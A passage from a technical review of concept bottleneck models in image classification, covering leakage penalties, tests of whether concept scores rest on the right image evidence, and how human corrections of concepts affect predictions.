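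The other remedy is an autoregressive model, which predicts the concepts in sequence, using earlier ones to predict later ones. This lets the model represent correlations between concepts, such as a blue forehead with a blue crown, without encoding them in the decimals of its concept predictions. In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, it was the most accurate of the five designs on both datasets, at 76.1 percent on CUB and 88.4 percent on AwA2. However, they think predicting concepts in sequence makes them less disentangled. The high accuracy on CUB should also be read with caution, because with per-species labels, predicting each concept from the others makes it easier to produce one species' exact list, whether or not the photograph shows those features. Parisini and colleagues add that modelling correlations prevents task leakage only if the model also rounds its concepts before using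 them.

### Penalties on leaked information

Galliamov and colleagues' penalty leaves the architecture unchanged and alters only the training objective. With $X$ for the input, $Z$ for the network's internal features, $C$ for the concepts and $Y$ for the label, training maximises

$$I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) - \beta\, I(X; C)$$

The last term penalises concepts for keeping information about the input, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The other two terms reward concepts that the internal features support and that predict the label. On CUB, the penalty raised the label accuracy of all five designs in the table above. On AwA2, it lowered the accuracy of four of the five by 0.5 to 1.3 points. A second version of the penalty did slightly better on some models.

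The objective does not target task leakage directly. Leaked information about the label increases $I(X; C)$, which the objective penalises, but it also increases $I(C; Y)$, which the objective rewards. The objective has no term for how much the *true* concepts reveal about the label. If $\beta$ is small, the reward can outweigh the penalty, so a gain in label accuracy is not by itself a sign that the concepts have become cleaner.

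Moreau and colleagues address this by turning the leakage score into a training penalty:

$$L_{\text{leak}} = \big(\hat U(\hat c_i) - \hat U(c_i)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat U$ is the same share as before, calculated by estimating mutual information from smooth curves fitted to the scores within each class. The curves must be smooth because training depends on how a small change in a score affects the penalty, and sorting scores into bins would destroy that information. Because the difference is squared, a score with too little information about the label is also penalized, which pushes the encoder to preserve the information that the true concept provides.

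The researchers developed the method on news articles paired with photographs. A jointly trained model without the penalty classified 98.1 percent of the articles correctly, compared with 98.5 percent for a network with no bottleneck. In such models, concepts that the encoder detected more accurately leaked less information about the label. The researchers therefore combined the penalty with a more flexible label predictor, which remains readable because it learns a separate curve for each concept's effect. They report that the resulting model is as accurate as networks without a bottleneck and leaks far less information.

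In this experiment, however, the "true" concept values came from CLIP and a text-matching model, not from people. A low penalty means the scores contain no more label information than those automatic values, which may already contain too much. The penalty also measures each concept separately, so training could lower it by spreading label information over several scores. Because the model was trained to keep this penalty low, a builder should check it with a different measure, such as comparing a probe on all the scores at once against a concept oracle.

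## Testing whether each concept score rests on the right evidence

A model can pass every leakage test and still give false explanations. Suppose the label predictor uses only the concept scores, and each score contains no more information than its concept's true value. The model may still compute its "curved beak" score from a bird's plumage, because birds with certain plumage usually have curved beaks. A concept is grounded when its score responds to the evidence a person would use to recognise it, which here is the beak. In the invented X-ray model, the "bone spurs" concept was not grounded because its score responded to a scanner mark.

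Fixing leakage does not correct this fault. When Raman and colleagues added a side channel to their models in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, the concept scores stayed just as sensitive to irrelevant parts of the image.

### When high concept accuracy is a warning

Saralajew and colleagues scored the same CUB models against both the concept labels shared by all photographs of a species and the concept labels crowdworkers gave each photograph.

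| Model and training labels | Accuracy on species lists | Accuracy on per-photograph marks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, species lists | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Concept embedding, species lists | 94.9% | 81.2% |
| Standard, per-photograph marks | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Concept embedding, per-photograph marks | 84.1% | 79.8% |

A program that only looked up each species' list would score 100 percent in the first column and about 82 percent in the second. The models trained on species lists have similar scores. This suggests but doesn't prove that they do the same, because errors in the marks also lower the scores in the second column.

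*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of mallards. Males and females share one list of concept labels, so an encoder with perfect concept accuracy has to predict the same plumage for both.

Concept and label accuracy can also stay almost the same while grounding changes greatly. In *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, Ramachandram (2026) built a CUB model with one attention map for each of 12 body parts. Each map weights every patch of the photograph, and the concepts for a part use only the patches that its map selects. The highest weight fell on or next to the right part in 8.0 percent of cases when the model was trained without part locations, and in 70.4 percent when it was given locations for every training photograph. Species accuracy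 rose only from 86.4 to 88.9 percent, and mean concept AUC from 0.73 to 0.76.

### Saliency maps

The easiest test is to draw a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its estimated contribution to one concept score. Margeloiu and colleagues did this for CUB models with three methods based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird under both joint and independent training. For "leg color", none of the three methods highlighted the leg. These results come from a few example photographs, and the researchers suspected that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept bottleneck models.

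Furby and colleagues measured the distance from the most salient pixel to the body part that the concept names, rather than relying on visual inspection. They could do this because CUB includes the position of each visible body part. Their model predicted concepts with 96.85 percent accuracy, yet the average distance was around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide. They obtained this figure with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. With integrated gradients, one of the methods that Margeloiu and colleagues had used, the distance was about a third greater for most parts. The model was the same in both cases, so part of any such distance is due to the method.

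Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a benchmark. They crop each photograph to the bird, find the peak of a concept's saliency map, and draw a 90 × 90 pixel box around it. The score is the share of images in which the box contains the body part the concept refers to, averaged over concepts. The table gives the range of scores across eight image networks they used as encoders.

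| Model | Peak near the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7–26.2% | 77.2–81.5% |
| Hard scores | 10.4–28.1% | 76.9–82.0% |
| Label-free (concept labels from CLIP) | 12.0–32.3% | 77.6–81.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' part-prototype model | 42.4–70.5% | 78.6–83.7% |

The standard model with the highest species accuracy had the lowest localisation score. Hard scores, a remedy for leakage, made little difference. The part-prototype model did much better, even without training on part locations. However, its maps come from its own prototypes, while the other models' maps come from a separate saliency method, so the difference in maps may explain some of its advantage.

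A map can also look convincing without reflecting what the model has learned. One check is to train the same model on shuffled labels, which should change its maps. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, tried this on a lung nodule model with a built-in gate that opens or closes each patch of the scan. Maps from training on shuffled labels matched the normal maps as closely as maps from two normal training runs matched each other. The gate had learned its pattern from nodule outlines supplied during training. With that pattern fixed, closed patches had exactly zero effect on the output. This guarantee shows which patches the model can use, but not whether they contain evidence for the concept.

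### Masking the evidence

A stronger test is to remove the evidence and see whether the score changes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a standard model's confidence that a bird had a grey forehead was 86.4 percent. It fell only to 82.7 percent after they removed the whole head from the photograph.

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on label-free models, blacking out a box around the part that each concept names. On CUB, one widely used model's scores kept 87 percent of their value on average, and VLG-CBM's kept 90 percent, even though its training uses boxes from an object detector. The scores of Jeon and colleagues' own model, which trains each concept to depend on patches that resemble the concept's learned prototype, kept 79 percent. On photographs of skin disease, the three figures were 81, 89 and 66 percent.

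VLG-CBM did better on a different test, in which a language model judged whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were visible in the photograph. The language model accepted 68 percent of VLG-CBM's concepts and 45 percent of the other label-free model's. So one model can be better than another at listing concepts that are present, yet rely less on the parts of the photograph where they appear.

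These deletion tests have no control. A black box makes any photograph look unusual, so a score may fall for that reason alone. Raman and colleagues therefore compare two masks. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine the concept. If $g_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ and $M(x, i)$ is the image with the region of concept $i$ masked, the two quantities are averages over images and concepts:

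$$\text{relevant} = \text{mean}\,\big|g_j(M(x,j)) - g_j(x)\big| \qquad \text{irrelevant} = \text{mean}\,\big|g_j(M(x,i)) - g_j(x)\big|$$

In the second, the region of concept $i$ does not overlap with that of $j$. A grounded concept has a large relevant value and a small irrelevant value.

The tests used CUB, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes, where each concept is the presence of an object), and artificial images in which each position holds a triangle or a square. The probabilistic model in the table represents each concept as a range of possible vectors.

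| Images | Model | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Standard | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial | Concept embedding | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | Standard | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | Concept embedding | 0.024 | 0.020 |
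| COCO | Probabilistic | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The top row shows that the test can detect a grounded concept. On CUB, by contrast, masking the right part had almost the same effect as masking a different one. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the researchers masked the tail. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave a similar result. Larger masks changed the scores for tail colour and shape more, but the model stayed confident in most of them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the model infers the tail's colour from other parts, such as the chest, perhaps because some training photographs hide the tail.

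Concept embedding and probabilistic models have been suggested as a possible remedy, partly because irrelevant masks affect them less. The table gives only limited support for this. On CUB, relevant masks hardly affected these models either, which suggests that their scores were not grounded. The strongest support comes from the probabilistic model on COCO, where the relevant mask had three times the effect of the irrelevant one.

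### Changing everything except the evidence

Raman and colleagues also ran two tests that change the image only outside the concept's region. In the harsher one, a search algorithm looks for the change that moves the concept's score the most. They ran it on the artificial images, where every shape is independent of the others, so the encoder has no shortcut to learn. All the encoders had perfect concept accuracy, but the search still moved scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for encoders with seven layers.

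The standard model that responded correctly to masks scored 1.0 on this test, the worst possible result. The masks show that the model normally uses the right shape, but the search shows that unusual pixels elsewhere can override it. Early stopping, penalties on large weights, and training on altered images did not solve the problem without lowering accuracy. The test's altered images may not resemble anything the model would encounter in use, so the test is better evidence about deliberate attacks than about ordinary errors.

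The milder test uses only real images. It compares each image with others that have the same true value for a concept but different surroundings, and records the largest difference in that concept's score. The difference shrank as the training set included more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 on artificial images with eight shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

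Correlated concepts caused trouble for Heidemann and colleagues' encoders. Raman and colleagues also show mathematically why such correlations are a problem. If chest and tail are the same colour in 95 percent of birds, a "white tail" score that depends only on the chest is right 95 percent of the time.

### The head as a stand-in for other parts

Saralajew and colleagues located concepts without a saliency method. In one of their models, each score comes from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels, so the position of the highest-scoring patch is known exactly. They counted a hit when the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the named part, in images 224 pixels wide. They included only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, which left about 68,000 image-concept pairs for the model trained on species lists and 77,000 for the one trained on per-photograph marks.

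| Part that the concept names | Hits with species lists | Hits with per-photograph marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.48 |

The 0.80 for head concepts does not by itself show good grounding, because a model that used the head for every concept would get the same result. The low figures for the other parts suggest that this model often used the head for those too. The head is distinctive, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so recognising the head is enough to predict the labels for the wings and belly. Per-photograph marks weakened this shortcut, and hits on the body more than doubled.

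Hits on tails and legs stayed rare, partly because these parts are small and at the edge of the bird. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a white throat and a white belly. The peak was closer to the right part in 51.9 percent of cases with species lists and 56.9 percent with per-photograph marks, compared with 50 percent by chance. Restricting a score to a small patch therefore makes its evidence easy to find, but doesn't ensure that it is the right evidence.

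The researchers then blurred parts of the photographs and measured how far the scores fell. They tested the patch model and a concept embedding model, both trained on species lists, and used two controls.

| Blurred area | Drop in patch model's score | Drop in concept embedding model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Part that the concept names | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |

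For the concept embedding model, blurring the right part changed the concept scores barely more than blurring an unrelated part did, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. The species prediction therefore used information that the blur removed. Since the scores hardly moved, most of the effect probably reached the label through the concept vectors. The reported rate has no control, so some of these changes might have happened whichever part of the photograph was blurred.

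The patch model's scores respond to the named parts on average, but much more strongly for head concepts than for others. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and by 0.135 for all others.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

The patch model's scores run from −1 to 1, while the concept embedding model's are probabilities between 0 and 1, so the gap between 0.437 and 0.034 does not mean that the patch model is 13 times better grounded. The two models also had different image networks and were tested on different sets of image-concept pairs, and the patch model received photographs cropped around the bird.

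Probabilities cause a further problem. The sigmoid function flattens out near 0 and 1, so the same loss of evidence can barely change a probability that starts near 1 but greatly reduce one that starts closer to 0.5. Suppose a mask lowers the logit by 3. If the logit was 6, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. If it was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, a drop of 0.61.

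Comparing masks within one model largely avoids these problems, since the effects of both masks are on the same scale. The flattening could explain why the concept embedding model's drop is small, but not why masking an unrelated part produces nearly the same drop. In Raman and colleagues' table, too, the difference between the effects of relevant and irrelevant masks is more informative than the size of either effect.

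### Evidence that suitable labels produce grounded concepts

Most of these failures occurred in CUB models trained on species lists. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, argue that such failures are caused by the labels, not the models. They created images of three playing cards, with each card as a concept and the poker hand as the class to predict. In two versions, the images used all 52 cards and the concept labels described the cards in each image. In a third, every image of a given hand showed the same three cards and so had the same concept labels, just as CUB's species lists give every image of a species the same labels.

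Concept accuracy was above 99.9 percent in all three versions and highest in the third. The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much of the positive evidence for a concept came from the right card. For most concepts in the first two versions, 70 to 80 percent did. In an ordinary network without concept labels, the share was 30 to 40 percent, about what an even spread over three cards would produce.

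In the third version, the share of evidence that came from the right card was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the encoder could not learn from the training data which card was which. The four of clubs was an exception. It appeared in two hands with different other cards, and the evidence for it came mostly from the right card. The deciding factor was therefore how much the combinations of cards varied, and per-image labels make it easier to vary them.

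The same researchers got weaker results on real chest X-rays. They used CheXpert, which has 224,316 images, with 13 findings as concepts, and compared the saliency maps with radiologists' outlines. Even for the best concepts, just under 40 percent of the positive evidence lay inside the outline. The share of negative evidence inside was almost the same, so the maps did not single out the outlined area as support for the finding. Per-image labels gave better results than shared labels for some findings, such as collapsed lung tissue, and worse results for others, such as lung opacity. With shared labels, the maps highlighted similar areas for every finding in an image, which can raise the score of any finding that happens to lie there.

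Furby and colleagues consider it critical that concepts are annotated accurately and appear in many different combinations. The CheXpert training labels fall short of the first condition, because a program extracted them from written reports and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. The card experiment supports both conditions, but cards are unusually easy to tell apart, and the evidence comes from saliency maps without a masking test. The standard model did pass a masking test on Raman and colleagues' artificial images, which also met both conditions.

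For someone choosing labels, these results are a further reason to label each image separately and to collect images that separate correlated concepts. Two other steps should also help:

- Leave hidden parts out of the concept penalty instead of filling in what is typical of the class.
- Mark the location of each part on a few images. In Ramachandram's experiment, locations on about 27 training photographs raised the share of correctly placed attention peaks from 8.0 to 52.8 percent.

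Per-photograph labels may lower measured accuracy, as they did on CUB, so a builder who compares the two kinds of label by accuracy alone would probably choose the kind with worse grounding.

### A masking test for each concept

The following procedure combines the controls from these studies. It requires knowing where each concept appears in a sample of test images, but it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

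1. For each concept, collect images that clearly show it and that the model scores as present. Set aside images where the part is hidden. If the model confidently reports the colour of a tail that no one can see, it is inferring the colour from something else.

2. Mask the part and record the new score. Cover every place where the evidence appears, such as both wings, since a score may legitimately survive if one wing remains visible. For a concept that describes the whole object, such as size, mask the background instead and check that the score stays the same.

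3. Starting again from the original image, mask a control area of the same size. Use a random area, an unrelated part, and any likely stand-in, such as the head of a bird or the corner of an X-ray.

4. Compare the two masked versions of each image. With $s_j$ for the score of concept $j$, the average contrast over $n$ images is

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\Big[s_j(x_{\text{control masked}}) - s_j(x_{\text{part masked}})\Big]$$

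A clearly positive value means that the score depends more on the part than on the control area, while a value near zero means that it depends on both about equally. Logits are preferable to probabilities if the model provides them.

5. Repeat the comparison with a different kind of mask, such as a blur instead of a black box. If the result changes, the model may be reacting to the mask itself.

6. Report $D_j$ separately for every concept and every control area, because an average over concepts can hide a stand-in. A negative value shows which area the score depends on instead. In the invented X-ray model, masking the bone leaves the "bone spurs" score at 1 and masking the corner of the film lowers it to 0, so $D_j$ is −1 with the corner as the control.

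## Testing what happens when a person corrects a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the correct one at test time. For example, a radiologist may notice that a model has scored "bone spurs" as absent on an X-ray with obvious spurs, and overwrite the score. An intervention test checks how the label changes after such a correction, whereas a masking test alters the image to see how a concept score changes. Many builders choose a concept bottleneck model because it allows these corrections, so the test also shows whether that feature works.

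### Running the test

In a simple model, a correction sets the concept score to 1 if the concept is present and 0 if absent. Models with unbounded scores need other values, and Espinosa Zarlenga uses 5 and −5. In a concept embedding model, a correction gives the label predictor the "present" or "absent" vector instead of a mixture of the two.

The analyst corrects one concept, then two, and so on, without retraining the model, and plots label accuracy against the share of concepts corrected. On CUB, the 112 concepts form 28 groups of mutually exclusive values, such as the possible wing colours, and researchers correct a whole group at once. The order of corrections changes the shape of the curve but not its endpoint. In a simple model, the endpoint is the label predictor's accuracy on true concept values, whatever the encoder predicts.

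Parisini and colleagues summarise that last point in an intervention score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = a_{\text{ref}} - a_{\text{all}}$$

Here $a_{\text{all}}$ is the model's label accuracy with every concept corrected, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of label predictor trained directly on the true concept values. Comparing the two avoids attributing low accuracy to leakage when the label predictor is too simple for the task. The two models of coloured shapes that both had perfect concept and label accuracy had intervention scores of 0 and 0.67.

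### Falling and flat curves

Leakage can make accuracy fall after a correction, even though the correction gives the model true information. In the earlier example, the label predictor distinguished species C from species D only by their "red wing" scores of 0.91 and 0.83. A correction sets both scores to 1, so accuracy on these birds drops from 100 to 50 percent.

Parisini and colleagues argue that a model that responds badly to corrections always has leakage, although a good response doesn't rule leakage out. The two-lamp model is an exception. Its encoder had learned both lamps backwards, but it gave the right label every time and its interconcept leakage score was zero. Correcting only the left lamp drops accuracy from 100 percent to 0, and correcting the right lamp as well brings it back to 100. The accuracy curve therefore exposes a real fault, but it is reversed concepts rather than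 leakage. The intervention score would miss this fault because it uses only the end of the curve.

Correlated concepts can also cause a temporary drop in accuracy. Suppose an encoder wrongly scores a grey bird's forehead and crown as blue. Correcting only the forehead produces a grey forehead with a blue crown, a combination the label predictor may never have received in training. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, note that such combinations can hurt predictions even when the concept set is complete. A drop that persists to the end of the curve is therefore better evidence of leakage than a temporary one.

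A flat curve suggests that the label predictor gets its information from somewhere other than the concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga found that the curves did not rise for several leaky models trained on CUB with only 22 concepts, including one with a large side channel. With all 112 concepts, the curves rose for the same kinds of model. The gain was very small for a concept embedding model trained without the usual random corrections. Before interpreting a flat curve, an analyst should count how many corrections changed a rounded value, because a model whose concepts were already right has little to gain.

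### Why a rising curve does not prove that the concepts are sound

A rising curve shows that the label predictor makes good use of correct concept values. It is weak evidence about the encoder, because each correction overwrites the encoder's output. At the second hospital in the invented X-ray example, where no scanner prints the mark, correcting the "bone spurs" score raises accuracy from 70 to 100 percent, even though the model has never detected a bone spur. The model will make the same mistake on the next X-ray unless someone repairs it.

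On CUB, the curve also looks better than it should because all photographs of a species share one concept list. When an analyst corrects the tail colour in a photograph that hides the tail, the correct value comes from the species' list, so the correction gives the model information about the label that a person looking at the photograph could not supply.

Training can also produce a rising curve without teaching the model to predict concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 neurons in an ordinary network to the 22 CUB concepts. Some training passes replaced the neurons' outputs with the true concept values and penalised wrong labels, but the training never penalised wrong concept predictions. The network's accuracy still rose as more neurons received true values at test time. The neurons' own outputs predicted the concepts with a mean AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for models trained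 on the same concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga sees this as evidence that such training aligns neurons with concepts, but it also means that a model can have a good curve and still predict concepts only moderately well.

Parisini and colleagues report that concept embedding models with more leakage may respond better to corrections, so the curve can be misleading about leakage in these models.

### The case against leakage

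The intervention test is central to a dispute over whether builders should try to eliminate leakage. Critics argue that leakage makes corrections unpredictable. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts cover. During training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the tumour-grade score. A clinician who corrects the grade then also erases or alters that information, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

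Critics also argue that leakage makes explanations impossible to interpret. If the label predictor uses information that no concept name describes, a person who sees only the scores and weights cannot work out how the model reached its prediction.

Leaky models may also be fragile when conditions change. Parisini and colleagues cite work showing that leakage can make it easier to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker alter predictions. Correcting concepts on images unlike those in the training data provides more direct evidence of this fragility.

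### Corrections on unfamiliar images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random black and white specks to CUB test photographs, altering up to 10 percent of the colour values. A person can still recognise a bird in such a photograph and correct the model's concepts. The table compares a plain bottleneck model with a residual post-hoc model, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network and a side channel that bypasses it.

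| Concept groups corrected | Plain, clean photos | Plain, noisy photos | Side channel, clean photos | Side channel, noisy photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 14.4% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| 40% | 90.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 86.3% | 40.6% |
| All | 98.0% | 98.0% | 88.1% | 50.3% |

Noise made both models much less accurate, but corrections fully restored accuracy only in the plain one. Once every concept is correct, the plain model's label predictor receives the same ones and zeros for a noisy photograph as for a clean one. In the other model, corrections do not change the side channel, which still carries information computed from the noisy photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. A post-hoc model without the side channel ended at about 84 percent on both clean and noisy photographs, which supports their explanation. Concept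 embedding models have the same weakness, because their "present" and "absent" vectors are also computed from the image.

The researchers propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that receives only those corrected values. CUB's 112 true values identify the species, so a model with all of them corrected should be right almost every time. The model with the side channel was right only half the time on noisy photographs, so its extra information made it less accurate than the corrected concepts alone would have.

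Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the model is uncertain. For each concept, it learns one fixed vector for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a residual vector computed from the image:

$$c_i^{\pm}(x) = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ are the fixed vectors, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ are the residual vectors, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy in bits of the predicted concept probability. At a probability of 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and 92 percent of the residual passes, while at 0.6 the entropy is 0.97 and 3 percent passes. Training also drops residuals at random so that the label predictor learns to work without them.

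When the researchers shrank test images to a quarter of their size and corrected every concept, MixCEM was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than two types of concept embedding model. On unaltered images, it was at most about two points less accurate than the best concept-based model. It did not always meet the minimum standard on two datasets with unreliable concept labels.

The method also depends on the encoder becoming uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. The encoder's predictions were less certain on noisy photographs, but an encoder that relies on a shortcut may be confidently wrong, which would let most of the residual through. The plain bottleneck model was more accurate than MixCEM on Koh and colleagues' bird photographs with shuffled backgrounds when all concepts were available and none were corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that corrections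 are impossible when an image is so degraded that an expert can't recognise the concept.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga later defended leakage, though without claiming that it is always harmless. The argument is that an incomplete concept set limits the accuracy of any model that uses only those concepts. To be more accurate, a model has to get the missing information from the input in some other way, which is by definition leakage.

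Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claim that leakage ruins corrections, pointing out that several leaky models, including standard concept embedding models and models with a small side channel, respond to corrections at least as well as a model with minimal leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the complaint about unreadable explanations can't be tested until critics define "interpretable" measurably. The concerns about changed conditions and shortcuts are legitimate, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts, but shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

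The defence therefore applies only to what Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign leakage. Suppose each concept's representation has two parts: $\bar C_i$, which a correction changes, and a residual $R_i$, which it leaves alone. With $R$ for all the residuals together and the subscript $-i$ for every concept except $i$, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

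$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Sufficiency means that the residuals contain all the information about the label that is in the input but missing from the concepts, which are insufficient on their own. Localisation means that a concept's information about the label is only in the part that a correction changes.

The earlier set of four equally common bird species illustrates both conditions. "Red wing" and "curved beak" identify species A and B but do not distinguish C from D, so the concepts are missing 0.5 bits on average. Suppose the encoder detects both concepts perfectly and has one unnamed unit, which is 0 for species C, 1 for species D, and random for A and B. This unit provides exactly the missing 0.5 bits, so the residual is sufficient.

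For someone who knows the beak shape, the true "red wing" value adds 0.69 bits of information about the species. The model's "red wing" score adds the same 0.69 bits for someone who knows both the beak shape and the unnamed unit, so localisation holds. If another unnamed unit also recorded the red wing, the score would add nothing for someone who knew that unit too, and localisation would fail. Correcting the score would then leave the copy in that unit unchanged, and the label predictor might keep using it.

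Espinosa Zarlenga is explicit that these conditions do not guarantee useful corrections, because a label predictor can ignore well-organised information. The proposed solution is to add a loss that measures label errors after all concepts have been corrected:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the encoder's output with every concept set to its true value. With cross-entropy as the label penalty, the lowest loss that any label predictor can achieve is

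$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

Training cannot change $H(Y \mid C)$, so minimising the loss maximises the information in the residuals, which is the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that a correction replaces exactly the concept part of the representation and that the label predictor is flexible enough to use any information it receives.

The loss does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. Reading a concept from the place where a correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

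### How much the CUB result supports

Espinosa Zarlenga used this loss to train the model with 500 unnamed units. On CUB with 22 concepts, that model reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model without a side channel. The two models predicted concepts almost equally well, with mean AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. The leaky model was also more accurate on average over the whole intervention curve, though it was already much more accurate before any intervention.

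Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest label-predictor weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models. For comparison, two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. This is good evidence that the loss changes how a model uses its concepts and that leakage does not have to ruin corrections.

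The overlap is weaker evidence that the explanation remains adequate, because it only shows which inputs have the largest individual weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The unnamed units also probably account for most of the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy, and an explanation in terms of the 22 concepts omits those units.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, so one might as well use the more accurate model. But if a model uses only the named concepts, its explanation includes everything the model used, even though it may omit facts that determine the species. A leaky model's explanation omits part of what the model used. Someone who mainly wants accurate predictions and a way to give the model hints may accept that omission, but a doctor who has to justify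 a particular decision may not.

Experiments on four other concept datasets gave similar results, as long as the leaked information survived corrections. Plain jointly trained models have only one number per concept, so a correction erases whatever else that number encoded. When these models were trained with the new loss on animal photographs, using 9 of the dataset's 85 concepts, they started out more accurate than an independent model but, as critics predict, lost accuracy as they received corrections. This suggests that a builder who wants some leakage should give it a path separate from the named scores.

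### When a true correction makes the prediction worse

Verghese and colleagues, who include Espinosa Zarlenga, tested the defence further. They point out that people rarely correct every concept. A model may have hundreds, and a user will probably check only a few, so good results after every concept has been corrected are not enough.

They define intervention harm for a model with concept scores $\hat c$ and a side channel $z$. Let $S$ be the set of concepts that a person corrects, and $\hat c^{(S)}$ the scores after those corrections. The side channel stays as it was. The average loss is

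$$R_S = \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(y,\, f(\hat c^{(S)}, z)\big)\Big]$$

and the harm is $\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$, where $R_\varnothing$ is the loss with no corrections. A positive value means that correcting those concepts made predictions worse on average. Harm is partial if some concepts remain uncorrected, and endpoint harm if none do.

Their theorem states that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model satisfies localisation exactly and comes as close as one likes to sufficiency. The proof uses an example in which a known concept $C$ and a missing factor $U$ are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is $Y = C + bU$. The encoder gets $C$ wrong with probability $p$. The side channel records whether $U$ differs from the *predicted* concept (1 if it does, 0 if not), rather than $U$ itself. The label predictor recovers $U$ by combining this record with the concept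 score.

Suppose $b = 10$, $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the true label is 1, and the encoder wrongly predicts $C = 0$.

| | Concept score | Side channel | Recovered $U$ | Predicted label | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The correction fixes the concept but makes the label predictor decode the side channel incorrectly, because the side channel still refers to the old score. If the encoder is wrong 1 percent of the time, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1, even though the side channel is only 0.08 bits short of the 1 bit that sufficiency requires. The harm grows without limit as $b$ increases.

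The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training tends to produce them. The harm also depends on how one measures errors. In this example, the predicted label is wrong with probability $p$ both before and after the correction, so accuracy doesn't change. However, the correction turns small errors into large ones, which matters for a drug dose but not for a bird species. A side channel that stored $U$ directly would reduce the loss on corrected concepts to zero, so a model that fully minimised $L_{\text{int}}$ would avoid this problem. Real training only approximates that minimum, so experiments are needed to measure the harm in practice.

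### Training for partial corrections

Verghese and colleagues add a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

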